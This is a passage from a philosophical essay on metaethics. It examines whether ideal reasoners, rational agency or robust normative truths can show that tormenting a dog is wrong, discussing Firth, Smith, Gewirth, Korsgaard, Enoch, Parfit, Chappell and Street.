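Gilbert Harman gives the more familiar example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organisation. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* describes him as someone who has not overlooked any evidence or argument, reasoned badly or suffered from weakness of will. If he is fully rational, then fully rational people don't all want to do what is right. Smith's best reply is that the criminal may be intellectually arrogant. If he brushes aside what nearly everyone else thinks, he may well be at fault, and we can say so without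 assuming that theft is wrong. But we can imagine a criminal who listens carefully, admits that he might be mistaken, and still wants the money. Smith has since abandoned his 1994 argument, partly because he could not say what arrogance is without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would share.

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same thing about ideal reasoners. Would they condemn tormenting the dog because it is wrong, or is it wrong because they would condemn it?

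If ideal reasoners would condemn an act because it is wrong, they are detecting wrongness that was already there. Robust realists can accept this and even agree that ideal reasoners would be excellent judges of morality. But the wrongness must then consist in something other than the judges' reaction, and we still don't know what.

Firth and Smith have to say that the torment is wrong because ideal reasoners would condemn it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* treats Smith's condition as enough for a robust form of realism if rational agents met it. The moral facts would then certainly not depend on what any actual person thought, and the tormentor could be mistaken about them. But, like Firth's facts, they would depend on idealised minds, so they would not be mind-independent in the stricter sense.

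The two theories differ, though, on whether moral facts could change. If Firth's observer is a normal human being with improvements, a change in human nature could change the moral facts. If every possible rational agent must converge, as Smith hoped, then cruelty would be wrong in every possible world, just as 7 is prime in all of them. But it would still be wrong *because* of what rational agents would want, so its wrongness would depend on minds even though it could never vary.

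Lenman points out that the verdict could turn out to be horrible. If reason would bring us and the Daleks to agree, we can't be sure beforehand that the Daleks wouldn't win the argument. He compares this to finding moral sentences written in the sky that tell us to be like Daleks. Most of us would lose interest in the sky, and he thinks we would lose interest in the requirements of reason too. This doesn't prove that the verdict would be false, because people can refuse to accept true things, but it is a difficulty for Firth and Smith. They will want to say that ideal reasoners would never approve of cruelty, but they can't defend this by saying that cruelty is wrong, because its wrongness would then explain the reasoners' verdict rather than depend on it.

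### What idealisation is for

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks that our responses make things valuable should prefer idealised responses to actual ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the argument before replying to it. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, so there would be no point in changing the battery. Similarly, improving a judge makes sense if there is an independent truth for the judge to find, which Firth and Smith deny.

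Defenders of this view could say that idealised desires give better results than actual ones. Someone may want to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is really petrol, and it would be absurd to say that drinking it is good for him. Enoch replies that many theories could fit the right results, and that picking one for this reason alone is ad hoc. Defenders could also point out that we trust our judgements more when we are well informed, but this doesn't help them either. He thinks we do so because we ordinarily suppose that there are independent facts about value and that information helps us find them.

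He does allow one defence, which is to say that our ordinary thinking about value is confused and to propose idealised responses as a replacement. Sobel observes that several prominent defenders of idealisation offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession is large.

Sobel's own defence concerns well-being, though he thinks it can be extended to reasons for action. He says idealising helps a person get right what the options would really be like. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. A desire that would survive accurate information is more truly a desire for the thing itself. The same reasoning explains why a careful ice-cream taster clears the palate between flavours and varies the order, even though nobody knows beforehand which flavour the taster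 will like best. So a theorist can have a reason to idealise without supposing that independent facts about value exist. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

The defence seems to justify giving a judge full information and a vivid imagination, but not obviously the rest of what Firth and Smith need. The tormentor may know exactly what the dog feels, and he wants the torment as it really is, so the ice-cream test gives us no reason to discount his desire. To discount it, we must require the judge to be disinterested, or to have more unified desires, and then explain why such a judge has authority over the tormentor. Saying that a disinterested judge is fairer relies on a moral standard that the judge was supposed to provide.

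### Different routes to an ideal self

Full information also poses a difficulty. In an earlier article, Sobel pointed out that nobody could get an accurate impression of every first kiss they might have had, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as a first kiss. Earlier experiences affect what later ones are like, so their order may matter.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this kind of problem for the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. The view would be easy to apply to a machine like Clippy if its goal were written in a separate part of its program, because an engineer could give it more knowledge without changing the goal. Human values, however, are mixed up with beliefs and habits, and idealisation is supposed to sort out the mixture and determine what those values are. We therefore can't test a method of idealisation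 by checking whether it leaves a person's true values unchanged.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealised self have read it? The altruist might call it brainwashing beforehand, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. Carlsmith also thinks it possible that two versions of you could learn the same information in a different order and end up with very different values. One of them might have a galaxy-sized brain and want to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it couldn't explain to you. It might insist that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

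Your present attitudes may not favour any one route, and if they do, it is unclear why your present opinions about methods should count for more than your present opinion of puppies. You can't consult your idealised attitudes until you know which idealised version of you to ask. It may be sensible to proceed in small steps, approving each before you take the next, but different first steps could still lead to different results. Carlsmith concludes that in the end you have to decide for yourself which of your hypothetical selves to listen to.

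This makes it less likely that all ideal reasoners would agree, since even idealised versions of one person might not. A robust realist could say that the best route is the one that leads to the truth about what is valuable. Firth and Smith can't say this, because on their theories there is no such truth independent of the ideal reasoners' verdict.

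## The view that every rational agent is already committed to morality

Firth's theory and Smith's 1994 theory both depend on predicting what idealised minds would approve of. Philosophers who follow Kant don't need such a prediction, because they say that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality, whether they like it or not. Similarly, a student who accepts Euclid's axioms is committed to Pythagoras's theorem before she has seen a proof. If she follows the proof and still rejects the theorem, she has made a mistake, and the theorem is still true.

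The tormentor's refusal to be persuaded therefore doesn't refute the view. A counterexample would have to be an agent whose agency doesn't commit them to morality. The student could still give up one of the axioms, but Kant's followers want premises that nobody can give up while continuing to act.

The error theorist J. L. Mackie denied that anyone has reasons of this sort. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) reads him as claiming that no argument could give a desire to do what is right to every rational agent who lacked one. A Kantian can agree that many agents would hear the argument and feel no such desire. Mackie also needs to show that these agents would be making no mistake, which the Kantian disputes.

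### Kant's categorical imperative

"Leave by half past six if you want to catch the 7:10 train" is what Kant called a hypothetical imperative. It applies to you only if you want to catch the train, whereas a categorical imperative applies whatever you want. On Kant's view, to find out whether someone has a moral obligation, you need to know their situation and that they are a rational agent, but not what they desire.

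In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant first states the categorical imperative as a rule to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the policy behind an act. Kant imagines a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need of money did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the man couldn't get a loan by making one. To will his maxim as a universal law, he would have to will both the policy and a world in which it is useless. Kant thinks this contradiction is in the man's own will, so it exists even if the man doesn't care about the lender.

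The man will probably say he doesn't want everyone to act like this, but wants other people to keep their promises so that his own false one will work. Kant therefore has to show that anyone who acts on a policy is committed to letting everyone act on it, and readers still disagree about how he meant to show this. Smith believes something close to Kant's conclusion but admits he doesn't understand the argument well enough to evaluate it.

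### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth published a more explicit argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) and later defended it in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* It runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
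5. Other people ought at least not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
7. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
8. Every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in the second line means good by whatever standard made the agent want to act, whether or not that standard is moral. A burglar regards getting into the house as good in this sense. Freedom is control over what one does, and well-being includes life, mental balance and the other things that anyone needs to act successfully. Gewirth concludes that I ought to respect other agents' rights as well as my own.

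He claims that every agent must accept these lines or fall into contradiction, but he doesn't assert them himself. The right in line 6 is only what he calls a prudential right, because I claim it on the basis of my own needs. It becomes a moral right when I have to grant it to others.

To show that I must claim the right, Gewirth supposes that I deny having it. I must then also deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. So I must accept that they may take them away, and that it is permissible for me not to have them. But this contradicts what I have already accepted, that I must have them.

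Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a page of class notes, calls it odd that doing wrong should be a kind of logical mistake, since people ought to feel guilty about doing wrong but not about logical mistakes. Gewirth could reply that the contradiction only shows why an agent has to accept the principle, and that the agent should feel guilty about violating somebody's rights, not about the contradiction.

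### From needing something to claiming a right to it

Martin Golding objected that a self-interested amoralist, who has no use for moral ideas, could accept that he needs freedom and well-being without claiming a right to them. "I must have them" states a need, so it doesn't conflict with "others may take them", which is about what morality permits. The amoralist might also decline to affirm or deny that anyone has rights, because he doesn't use the word.

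Gewirth replies that "must" and "may" are both prudential here, and that the amoralist can't avoid such words. Suppose the amoralist's building is on fire and he will survive only if he leaves by the back door. If he is even minimally prudent, he accepts that he ought to leave that way. Gewirth infers that the amoralist must also accept that he ought to be free to do so, and therefore that other people ought not to block the door. The amoralist is then saying what others ought to do for his sake, which Gewirth thinks amounts to claiming a right.

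The doubtful inference is from "I ought to leave" to "I ought to be free to leave". Suppose two shipwrecked swimmers reach a plank that will hold only one of them. Each ought, prudentially, to hang on to it, but neither has to think that the other ought to let go, because he can see that his rival has the same prudential reason to hang on. Gewirth points out that slaves can claim a right to freedom against masters who don't recognise it. This shows that people can claim rights without prior agreement, which Golding had doubted. But the slaves are making a moral claim, and we still don't know whether a swimmer who makes no moral claims has to claim such a right.

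The best defence of Gewirth's inference is probably Deryck Beyleveld's *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* Beyleveld argues that an agent, Agnes, ought to defend what she needs for whatever she wants, or give up wanting it. Since she needs some things for any purpose, she can't understand herself as an agent without accepting that she ought to defend those things from interference against her will. She must therefore oppose such interference, and Beyleveld thinks that only a belief in her right to be free of it would require her to do so.

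Beyleveld also asks what would happen if Agnes became impartial and let the commitments of another agent, Brian, govern her conduct as her own do. She would then have to defend Brian's freedom and well-being, which means granting him a right to them. He argues that impartiality couldn't have this result unless Agnes were already committed to a right of her own.

I don't think this supplies the missing step. The swimmer opposes losing the plank without thinking that its loss would wrong him. In Brian's case, the conclusion may depend mostly on impartiality, because someone who lets another person's needs govern her conduct has already given him a claim on her, whatever she previously thought about her own needs.

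### From my claim to everyone's

Suppose Agnes does have to claim a right. Gewirth has an ingenious argument that she must then accept that all other agents have it too. To use an example from Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), she might say that she has the right only because she is an American. She would then have to accept that she would not have it if she weren't one. But she would still be an agent, and every agent has to claim the right. The same goes for any other feature that an agent might lack, so being an agent must be enough to have the right, and Agnes must accept that Brian has it because he is an agent.

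Bernard Williams and others objected that Agnes claims the right because she needs her own freedom, and she doesn't need Brian's. If her reasoning applies to everyone, Brian must claim a right because of his own needs, but it doesn't follow that Agnes must respect it. Andrew Chitty made a related objection, and Beyleveld and Bos replied to it in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*.

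Beyleveld thinks the critics have mistaken the basis of Agnes's claim. Her needs determine what she claims a right *to*, but she has to claim a right because doing so is part of understanding what it is to be an agent. Agnes couldn't be the particular agent she is without being an agent, so she can't treat her claim as resting on something unique to her.

This is a good defence of extending the right to Brian, but it makes the original claim harder to explain. We could easily see why Agnes would object to losing her freedom when she needed it for her own purposes. If her reason is instead her understanding of agency, we need to know why that understanding involves a claim against other people.

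Beyleveld has another argument for people who already believe that all agents deserve equal concern and respect. They too want whatever any agent needs in order to act, so they should accept Gewirth's principle. The argument may well persuade someone who believes in human rights, but the tormentor could reject its premise.

His victim is also a dog. Gewirth thought that beings who fall short of full agency have these rights in proportion to how close they come to it. Beyleveld rejects that reasoning and argues that we have some duties to beings that don't appear to be agents, because we can't be certain which beings are.

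### Korsgaard and private reasons

Kant also said that we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Christine Korsgaard defends a version of this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and that they answer by appealing to some conception of themselves, perhaps as a parent, a doctor or a friend. They could give up any of these roles, but without some such conception they would have no reasons at all. They need one because they are human, meaning that they reflect on what to do. So anyone who treats being a parent as a source of reasons is implicitly treating their own humanity as valuable.

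The obvious objection is that this gives me a reason to value my humanity and you a reason to value yours, but that these reasons are private, each with authority only over the person who has it. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone can't answer this objection, but she denies that reasons are private. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be intelligible to only one person, she argues that reasons, like meanings, are public. If you ask someone who is hurting you how he would like it if you did the same to him, he can't hear the question as mere noise. He understands that you are giving him a reason to stop. She thinks an animal's cries can give us reasons too.

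But you can understand someone's reason without sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to save his queen, and takes it anyway. The tormentor may understand the dog's cries in the same way. Korsgaard needs to show that he can't understand them without having some reason to stop, and the comparison with language doesn't seem to show this.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith now also thinks the argument should begin with agency. In the abstract of *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that the answer in his 1994 book was wrong and that the metaphysics of agency is a more promising place to look. To show the problem with that answer, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully examine each other's premises and end up as a utilitarian and a contractualist. Smith could not say which of them had started from credible premises without already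 knowing what was desirable.

Smith's new argument is meant to have no moral premises. He defines an agent as anything whose desires and beliefs about means combine to produce behaviour aimed at satisfying those desires. Infants, magpies and great white sharks all qualify. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. A good parasite, for example, feeds successfully off its host, and we can say this without admiring parasites. Smith thinks that agents can similarly be better or worse as agents. An ideal agent does what it has reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning it would still have succeeded if circumstances had been different.

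This doesn't yet determine what agents have reason to do. Smith compares two answers and prefers the one that makes an ideal agent's success more robust, as long as it makes no more extravagant assumptions about what exists. On the Humean answer, an agent's reasons come from the desires it already has, made coherent and combined with self-control and knowledge of means. Such an agent's success is fragile. A man who pursues what he wants at twenty may destroy his ability to get what he wants at sixty. Other people may also get in his way, unless their desires happen to fit with his, he can dominate them, or he never meets them.

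Smith therefore gives the ideal agent two further desires. One is that all agents have the capacities to work out how to get what they want and then get it. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, as long as that person can satisfy their desires without interfering with anyone else's use of them. He also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Losing either desire would be a fault, but an agent who lost one could still act well through self-control. The others could do the same, so each agent's success would depend less on luck.

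The moral requirements follow because Smith still thinks what you have reason to do is what your ideal counterpart would want you to do. Everyone's ideal counterpart wants to help and not to interfere, so everyone capable of having such reasons has a reason to help and not to interfere, whatever they actually want. Sharks are agents but can't have these reasons, because they can't think of themselves as open to criticism. An act is wrong if there is a decisive reason of this kind against it. If "all agents" includes magpies, it presumably includes dogs, and the tormentor is interfering with a dog. Smith no longer thinks ideal agents must agree about everything else.

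It remains unclear why an ideal agent should care about others. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, sets out an earlier version of Smith's argument, which begins with conflict inside one mind. Suppose someone wants to believe that his business is sound whatever the accounts show. He can't be sure of both satisfying this desire and knowing the truth, so his mind would be more coherent if he had a stronger desire not to interfere with his own thinking, now or later. Smith then argued that it would be arbitrary to protect his own thinking but not that of other agents, on whom he also relies. Davis says this move from oneself to others has long been controversial.

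The 2024 argument has a similar weakness. My success is more secure if other agents don't interfere with me, but if I don't interfere with them, it is their success that becomes more secure. Smith can reply that he is looking for a single standard for all agents, and that each is safer under one that forbids interference. But parasites might all feed more securely if none crowded out another, and we still wouldn't call one a bad parasite for crowding out its rivals.

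Smith admits that he hasn't shown his conception of an ideal agent to be the best, and he defers that argument. He also accepts that the reasons to help and not to interfere are vague and need weighing against each other. Davis gives the example of someone about to take a drug that may impair their reasoning, where stopping them would both help and interfere. Smith expects that people will have to settle some of these questions by agreeing on social rules.

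### Why be an agent?

Philosophers call the attempt to derive requirements from the nature of agency *constitutivism*. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care about the result, even if the derivation works. Someone who moves a bishop straight up the board isn't playing chess, but this is no criticism of him unless he has a reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch imagines a person who is told that he can't be an agent without being committed to morality, and who replies that he is happy to be a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without whatever feature brings the commitment. If he has a reason to be an agent instead, it must come from somewhere other than the nature of agency.

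Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that a chess player can leave the board to think about whether to go on playing, but nobody can leave agency in this way, because thinking about what to do is itself an exercise of agency. Even a person considering suicide is using their agency to decide whether to end it. There may be creatures with no interest in agency, but they don't ask for reasons. If one of them happened to make the sounds of Enoch's question, Ferrero thinks it would have no more philosophical significance than a parrot reciting it.

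Enoch suggests that the shmagent might admit that he can't stop playing the game of agency but play under protest, without adopting its aims. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint, for example, might move the pieces correctly without caring whether he wins. Ferrero answers that going through the motions is something you do on purpose, so pretending to be an agent is a way of being one.

Ferrero's reply does show that nobody can stand outside agency and demand a reason to enter it. But the tormentor isn't demanding one. He already has aims and chooses means to them, and nothing in the reply shows that this commits him to kindness. Ferrero doesn't claim otherwise, and sets aside the question of whether anyone can derive particular moral norms from agency. If being an agent only means having aims and pursuing them, agency is very hard to avoid but seems compatible with cruelty. If it also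 means respecting other agents, agency rules out a good deal of cruelty, but the tormentor may not be an agent in that sense.

A further question for Smith's theory is why the tormentor should care about being an ideal agent. He can't help being an agent, but he can easily avoid being an ideal one. He might see no reason to become one, just as a burglar can recognise what would make him a better burglar and see no reason to improve.

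Beyleveld tries to avoid this difficulty. He agrees that a person who rejects morality is still an agent, but thinks that such a person has misunderstood what being an agent is. If the person asks why he should care, Beyleveld replies that the person can't coherently attribute motives to himself while implying that he isn't an agent. This answer is reasonable if Gewirth's argument works, but it gives no independent reason to think that the argument does work. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that Enoch's objection is weaker than many philosophers suppose, but that both they and their opponents have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

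Ferrero concedes that his reply disarms one kind of sceptic without refuting him. He mentions Barry Stroud's 1968 argument that we can't infer how things are from what we have to think. Even if no agent can consistently deny that other agents have rights, they might not have them. Beyleveld suggests that an obligation may consist only in the fact that every agent is required to accept it. The wrongness of cruelty would then depend on what agents have to think, though not on anyone's opinion of it.

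## The view that moral facts hold whatever any reasoner would conclude

Robust realists hold that the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on what agents think, or even on what they have to think. On their view, tormenting a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog. A good reasoner can detect this, but the torment would still be wrong if every reasoner missed it.

An internet essay, *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, points out that predators were ripping out other dinosaurs' throats long before anyone had a moral belief. It seems obvious that the victims' agony was bad, which is hard to explain if badness comes from people's actual opinions. This isn't a problem for Firth, whose ideal observer needn't exist, but a robust realist would insist that the observer would disapprove because the agony was bad.

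William FitzPatrick, in a chapter of Michael Brady's collection *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), defends the view that moral properties are irreducibly normative, meaning that only normative concepts can pick them out. Some other realists think "wrong" refers to a complicated cluster of ordinary properties, of the kind scientists study, for which we have no other word. Gibbard thinks someone who judges that a person ought to leave a burning building is making a plan for that situation, not describing the act of leaving. FitzPatrick thinks both accounts miss that wrongness is a further feature of the act, and that people sometimes believe an act is wrong because they have grasped that it is.

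Parfit agrees that normative truths are irreducible but denies that they add anything strange to the universe. Chappell (2021) explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that Parfit compares them to truths about numbers, which don't require numbers to exist in space or in some separate realm. Chappell doubts that this position is coherent. Parfit also thinks that normative truths have no effects, so they can't cause anyone to believe them or act on them.

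### Sanity as responsiveness to reasons

A realist could say that the tormentor is perfectly sane but wrong about cruelty. Parfit goes further and argues that a fully rational person who knows the facts responds to the reasons those facts provide, and that some of these reasons don't depend on what the person wants.

Parfit's main example is agony. Suppose a woman will have an operation next week that will be agonising without an anaesthetic. She could have one free, but she doesn't care now what she will feel then. If her reasons come only from her present desires, she may have no reason to ask for the anaesthetic. Parfit finds this incredible. Sobel has replied that someone who thinks reasons come from desires could add a principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Once the operation begins, the woman will badly want the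 pain to stop, so on this principle she has a reason to act today.

Chappell answers that this gives her a reason to *do* something about the agony but no reason to *want* to avoid it. A desire to be in agony, even in someone who didn't enjoy it at all, would also count for as much as an equally strong desire to escape it. Some philosophers will accept these consequences, so the argument has force mainly for people who find them absurd.

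Parfit thinks we can know that agony is bad in much the way we know that two and two make four. Both truths are self-evident, meaning that anyone who fully understands them is justified in believing them without doing an experiment. Self-evident truths needn't be obvious, and people can be mistaken about which truths are self-evident. A student who can recite every line of a proof but can't see that the conclusion follows lacks some mathematical ability. On Parfit's view, someone who knows what agony is like but sees no reason to avoid it also lacks an ability, and being consistent doesn't make up for that. He imagines a man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays, and this man would not become more rational if he stopped minding it on Wednesdays too.

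In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) extends this to a whole mind. He calls a psychology "fitting" if it responds to the reasons that actually exist. A fitting mind that accepts a claim tends to believe what that claim gives it reason to believe, and it desires for their own sake the things that are desirable for their own sake. Such a mind might accept modus ponens, expect the future to resemble the past, and start from the assumption that pain is bad. It would have to understand why slavery is wrong well enough to recognise the same considerations in an unfamiliar case, rather than merely repeat the sentence "slavery is wrong".

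Clippy isn't sane by this standard, however good its predictions are, because it doesn't want the things that are worth wanting. Mackie supposed that an objective good would have to attract anyone who knew about it, which would make Clippy hard to explain. Parfit thinks a mind can know about a reason and still ignore it.

The tormentor might admit that his own agony would give him reasons but deny that the dog's agony does. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains an argument against this position. Most people think it irrational to choose a much worse pain merely because it will come later. A good explanation is that pain is bad because of how it feels, which doesn't depend on when it occurs. But how a pain feels doesn't depend on whose it is either, so the same explanation gives you a reason to care about other people's pain, and presumably a dog's. The tormentor could try to defend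 prudence differently, perhaps by saying that his future pain matters because it will be *his*. Parfit would then ask why he should care about his future self when he could equally well care only about the present.

### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Enoch has a more general argument for normative truths, which he first gave in his dissertation, *An Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2003), and developed in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). It goes roughly as follows:

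1. When we deliberate about what to do, we commit ourselves to there being irreducibly normative truths about what we have reason to do.
2. We can't reasonably give up deliberating.
3. If we can't reasonably give up a project, and the project can't do without something, we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

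The first step is appealing because choosing between two jobs is unlike taking one of two identical tins of soup from a shelf. You just take a tin, but with the jobs you try to work out which would be better, and you worry about getting it wrong. If you became convinced that there was nothing to get wrong, you might as well toss a coin. Enoch concludes that when deliberation goes well, we discover the answer rather than create it.

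But perhaps deliberation only feels like a search for mind-independent truths. You might be trying to find out what you would want if you thought about the jobs properly. You could get that wrong too, as Sobel pointed out about Anna and the job in Leeds. Enoch can reply that you are thinking about the jobs, not about yourself, and that you are often unsure whether to trust your desires. But this reply depends on taking the experience of deliberating at face value.

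Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, doubts that normative truths would settle deliberation. You could know that you ought to take a job in Leeds and still wonder whether to take it. He suggests that normative knowledge may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding what to do.

Most of the problems are in the third step. An assumption can be useful, or even unavoidable, and still be false. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without assuming that earlier events haven't already fixed their choice, but that wouldn't show that the choice is free. In *Deliberative Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett challenge Enoch on whether the needs of deliberation can justify a belief.

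Enoch answers by comparing deliberation with explanation. Physicists believe in electrons because they can't explain what they observe nearly as well without them, and some philosophers believe in numbers because physics can't do without them. This way of reasoning needs a justification, since the universe might not have suited our attempts to explain it. Enoch thinks we are justified in relying on good explanations because we can't reasonably give up trying to understand the world. We can't reasonably give up deciding what to do either, so he thinks we are equally justified in believing in what deliberation requires.

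Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, argues that Enoch's comparison fails. There does seem to be an important difference. An electron can explain a mark on a detector only if the electron exists. But when you choose between jobs, your *belief* that one is better seems able to guide you whether or not it is true. Enoch's comparison does give critics reason to explain why good explanations justify belief, but they can do this without granting that everything we need to assume is likely to be true.

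In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to repair the argument by replacing deliberation with inquiry. She argues that creatures like us need to believe in normative facts to inquire successfully. Since inquirers are trying to find things out, this connects the belief more closely with truth, but it may not be closely enough. A false belief can also help an inquirer, as when an overconfident scientist perseveres with an experiment that a more realistic scientist would have abandoned.

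Even if Enoch's argument works, it doesn't show that cruelty is wrong, because there could be truths about which job to take and none about how to treat dogs. His other main argument is about morality. He thinks that when two people's mere preferences conflict, neither should insist on getting their way. If you want to play tennis and your friend wants to see a film, you should find an impartial way to decide. But suppose a neighbour wants the tormentor to stop. If her objection were a mere preference, she should look for a fair compromise, perhaps letting him torment the dog on alternate days. She plainly shouldn't, which suggests that her objection is more than a preference.

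This is a good argument against treating morality as a matter of taste. It is less effective against Firth and Smith, who can say that ideal judges would support the neighbour's objection but not the tormentor's wish. An error theorist will deny that she ought to do anything.

### Parfit's prediction of agreement

Robust realism doesn't imply that good reasoners will agree, but Parfit thought he had to defend the claim that they would. In *On What Matters* (2011), he considers what would follow if people had deeply conflicting normative beliefs even in ideal conditions, where they know the relevant non-moral facts, use the same concepts and are free from distorting influences. These conditions don't require people to have the right values. If people still disagreed, Parfit thought, he could not rationally believe that he was able to recognise normative truths when so many others couldn't.

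Parfit was optimistic partly because ordinary moral disagreements often involve ignorance, distorting influences or people talking past each other. As Baumann (2018) explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, Parfit was more worried about disagreement among philosophers who had thought hard about the same questions and seemed as reliable as he was. He therefore tried to show that the best versions of three major moral theories agree.

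Parfit starts with a Kantian theory, on which we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will. He argues that everyone has strong reasons to want whatever outcome is impartially best, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Rule consequentialists recommend these same principles, and Parfit adds that they are probably also the ones nobody could reasonably reject, as contractualists require. He describes Kantians, rule consequentialists and contractualists as "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

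Baumann objects that even if the theories agree about which acts are wrong, they disagree about why. A Kantian may condemn a lying promise because its maxim couldn't be a universal law, while a consequentialist condemns it because of the results of accepting such promises. Agreement about the verdict would be enough for the question of whether sane reasoners would accept that cruelty is wrong. But Parfit's argument depends on everyone having reasons to care about the impartially best outcome, which Harman's criminal would deny. The argument may show that three groups of moral philosophers agree more than they thought, but not that someone outside all three would join them.

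Parfit feared that irresolvable disagreement would threaten the belief that anything matters. A review of *On What Matters, Volume III* reports that his disagreements with philosophers such as Williams, Gibbard, Railton and Street deeply unsettled him, and that he worked to show that some of them were only apparent. Disagreement might show only that we can't recognise moral facts, but even then we would have much less reason to believe in them.

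Chappell thinks realists shouldn't make even their moral knowledge depend on agreement. Disagreement matters when it suggests that someone has made a mistake. If your thermometer reads 18 degrees and your friend's reads 25, you have a reason to check yours. But suppose you meet someone who thinks pain is good, and you know that neither of you has made a logical error. You disagree because you started from different assumptions. You already knew that a consistent person could hold this view, and Parfit himself thought that possibility was no great threat. Chappell asks why it should be a greater threat if such a person actually exists.

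Parfit later replied that merely possible disagreement would be a much weaker challenge than deep actual disagreement. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell complains that Parfit gave no argument for this and invites readers to supply one. A commenter argued that if many human beings started from different values even in ideal conditions, that would be evidence that human beings, ourselves included, don't reliably start from the right ones. Chappell objected that disagreement with creatures produced by a quantum accident in a swamp would then be no evidence about our own reliability, and the commenter accepted this.

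The commenter seems right about that. If thermometers from the same factory keep giving different readings, you have some reason to distrust yours, and a faulty thermometer from elsewhere doesn't give you any more. Still, how much you doubt should depend on how much disagreement there is and how sure you were to begin with. A realist might become less confident about a moral question that divides careful people everywhere and remain very confident that agony is bad.

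### The unpersuaded mind

Robust realists don't need an argument that would persuade the tormentor or the mind with the little grey man in it. Parfit imagines a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. They couldn't do it, but the clock might still be right. Chappell similarly thinks that trying to persuade a sceptic who questions everything is hopeless. A realist only has to show that her own beliefs don't require her to give up her claim to moral knowledge. A perfectly coherent Dalek therefore wouldn't refute robust realism, though one that was also fully rational would refute Smith's 1994 theory.

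But a Dalek could defend its view in the same way. It could say that a fitting mind sees the value of extermination, that humans are consistent and well informed but insane, and that it doesn't need to persuade them. Chappell accepts that mistaken views can have the same structure as correct ones. He thinks they are wrong in substance, and that no neutral procedure will show which views are mistaken. In his view, all anyone can do is try to make their beliefs fit together as plausibly as possible and hope that they started from roughly the right place.

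An examiner could test a mind for consistency, knowledge of the facts and skill at achieving its aims without having any opinion about cruelty. To judge it sane in Parfit's sense, she would also have to decide whether a dog's agony is a reason not to torment it. She would therefore have to answer that question herself before she could identify a sane reasoner to ask.

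## The view that coherent reasoners can differ about value without error

Sharon Street holds, roughly, that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own evaluative attitudes once they fit together. Two people who start from different values can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how to live without either making a mistake. If this were true of all minds, the examiner would have an easier job. She could check that a mind's attitudes were coherent and its factual beliefs true, and then work out what followed from its values, without having any view about dogs.

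### Reasons from a person's own standpoint

Street calls her view constructivism. Philosophers often use that word for theories on which the right answer is whatever a certain procedure produces. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, finds this description inadequate and proposes one based on the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who values things. On her account, a claim about a person's reasons is true if it follows from that person's standpoint, given the non-normative facts.

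To adapt an example of John Rawls's, suppose a gifted mathematician cares most about counting blades of grass. If a calculator would help her count them, she has a reason to buy one. We can see this without sharing her enthusiasm, just as an atheist can see what follows from Catholic doctrine.

Schwartz and Velasco (2019) try to make Street's informal account more exact. They say that "S ought to do *x*" is true if S's set of evaluative attitudes entails doing *x*. The definition doesn't mention anyone else's attitudes, or any fact about value that S might have overlooked.

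People can still be wrong about their reasons. The mathematician might not realise that a calculator would help, or might not have noticed what her own values imply. Street also thinks some implications hold for anybody who values anything. If a woman said she had a conclusive reason to catch the 7:10 train, knew that she must leave by half past six, and saw no reason at all to leave by then, Street would doubt that she really took herself to have a reason to catch it.

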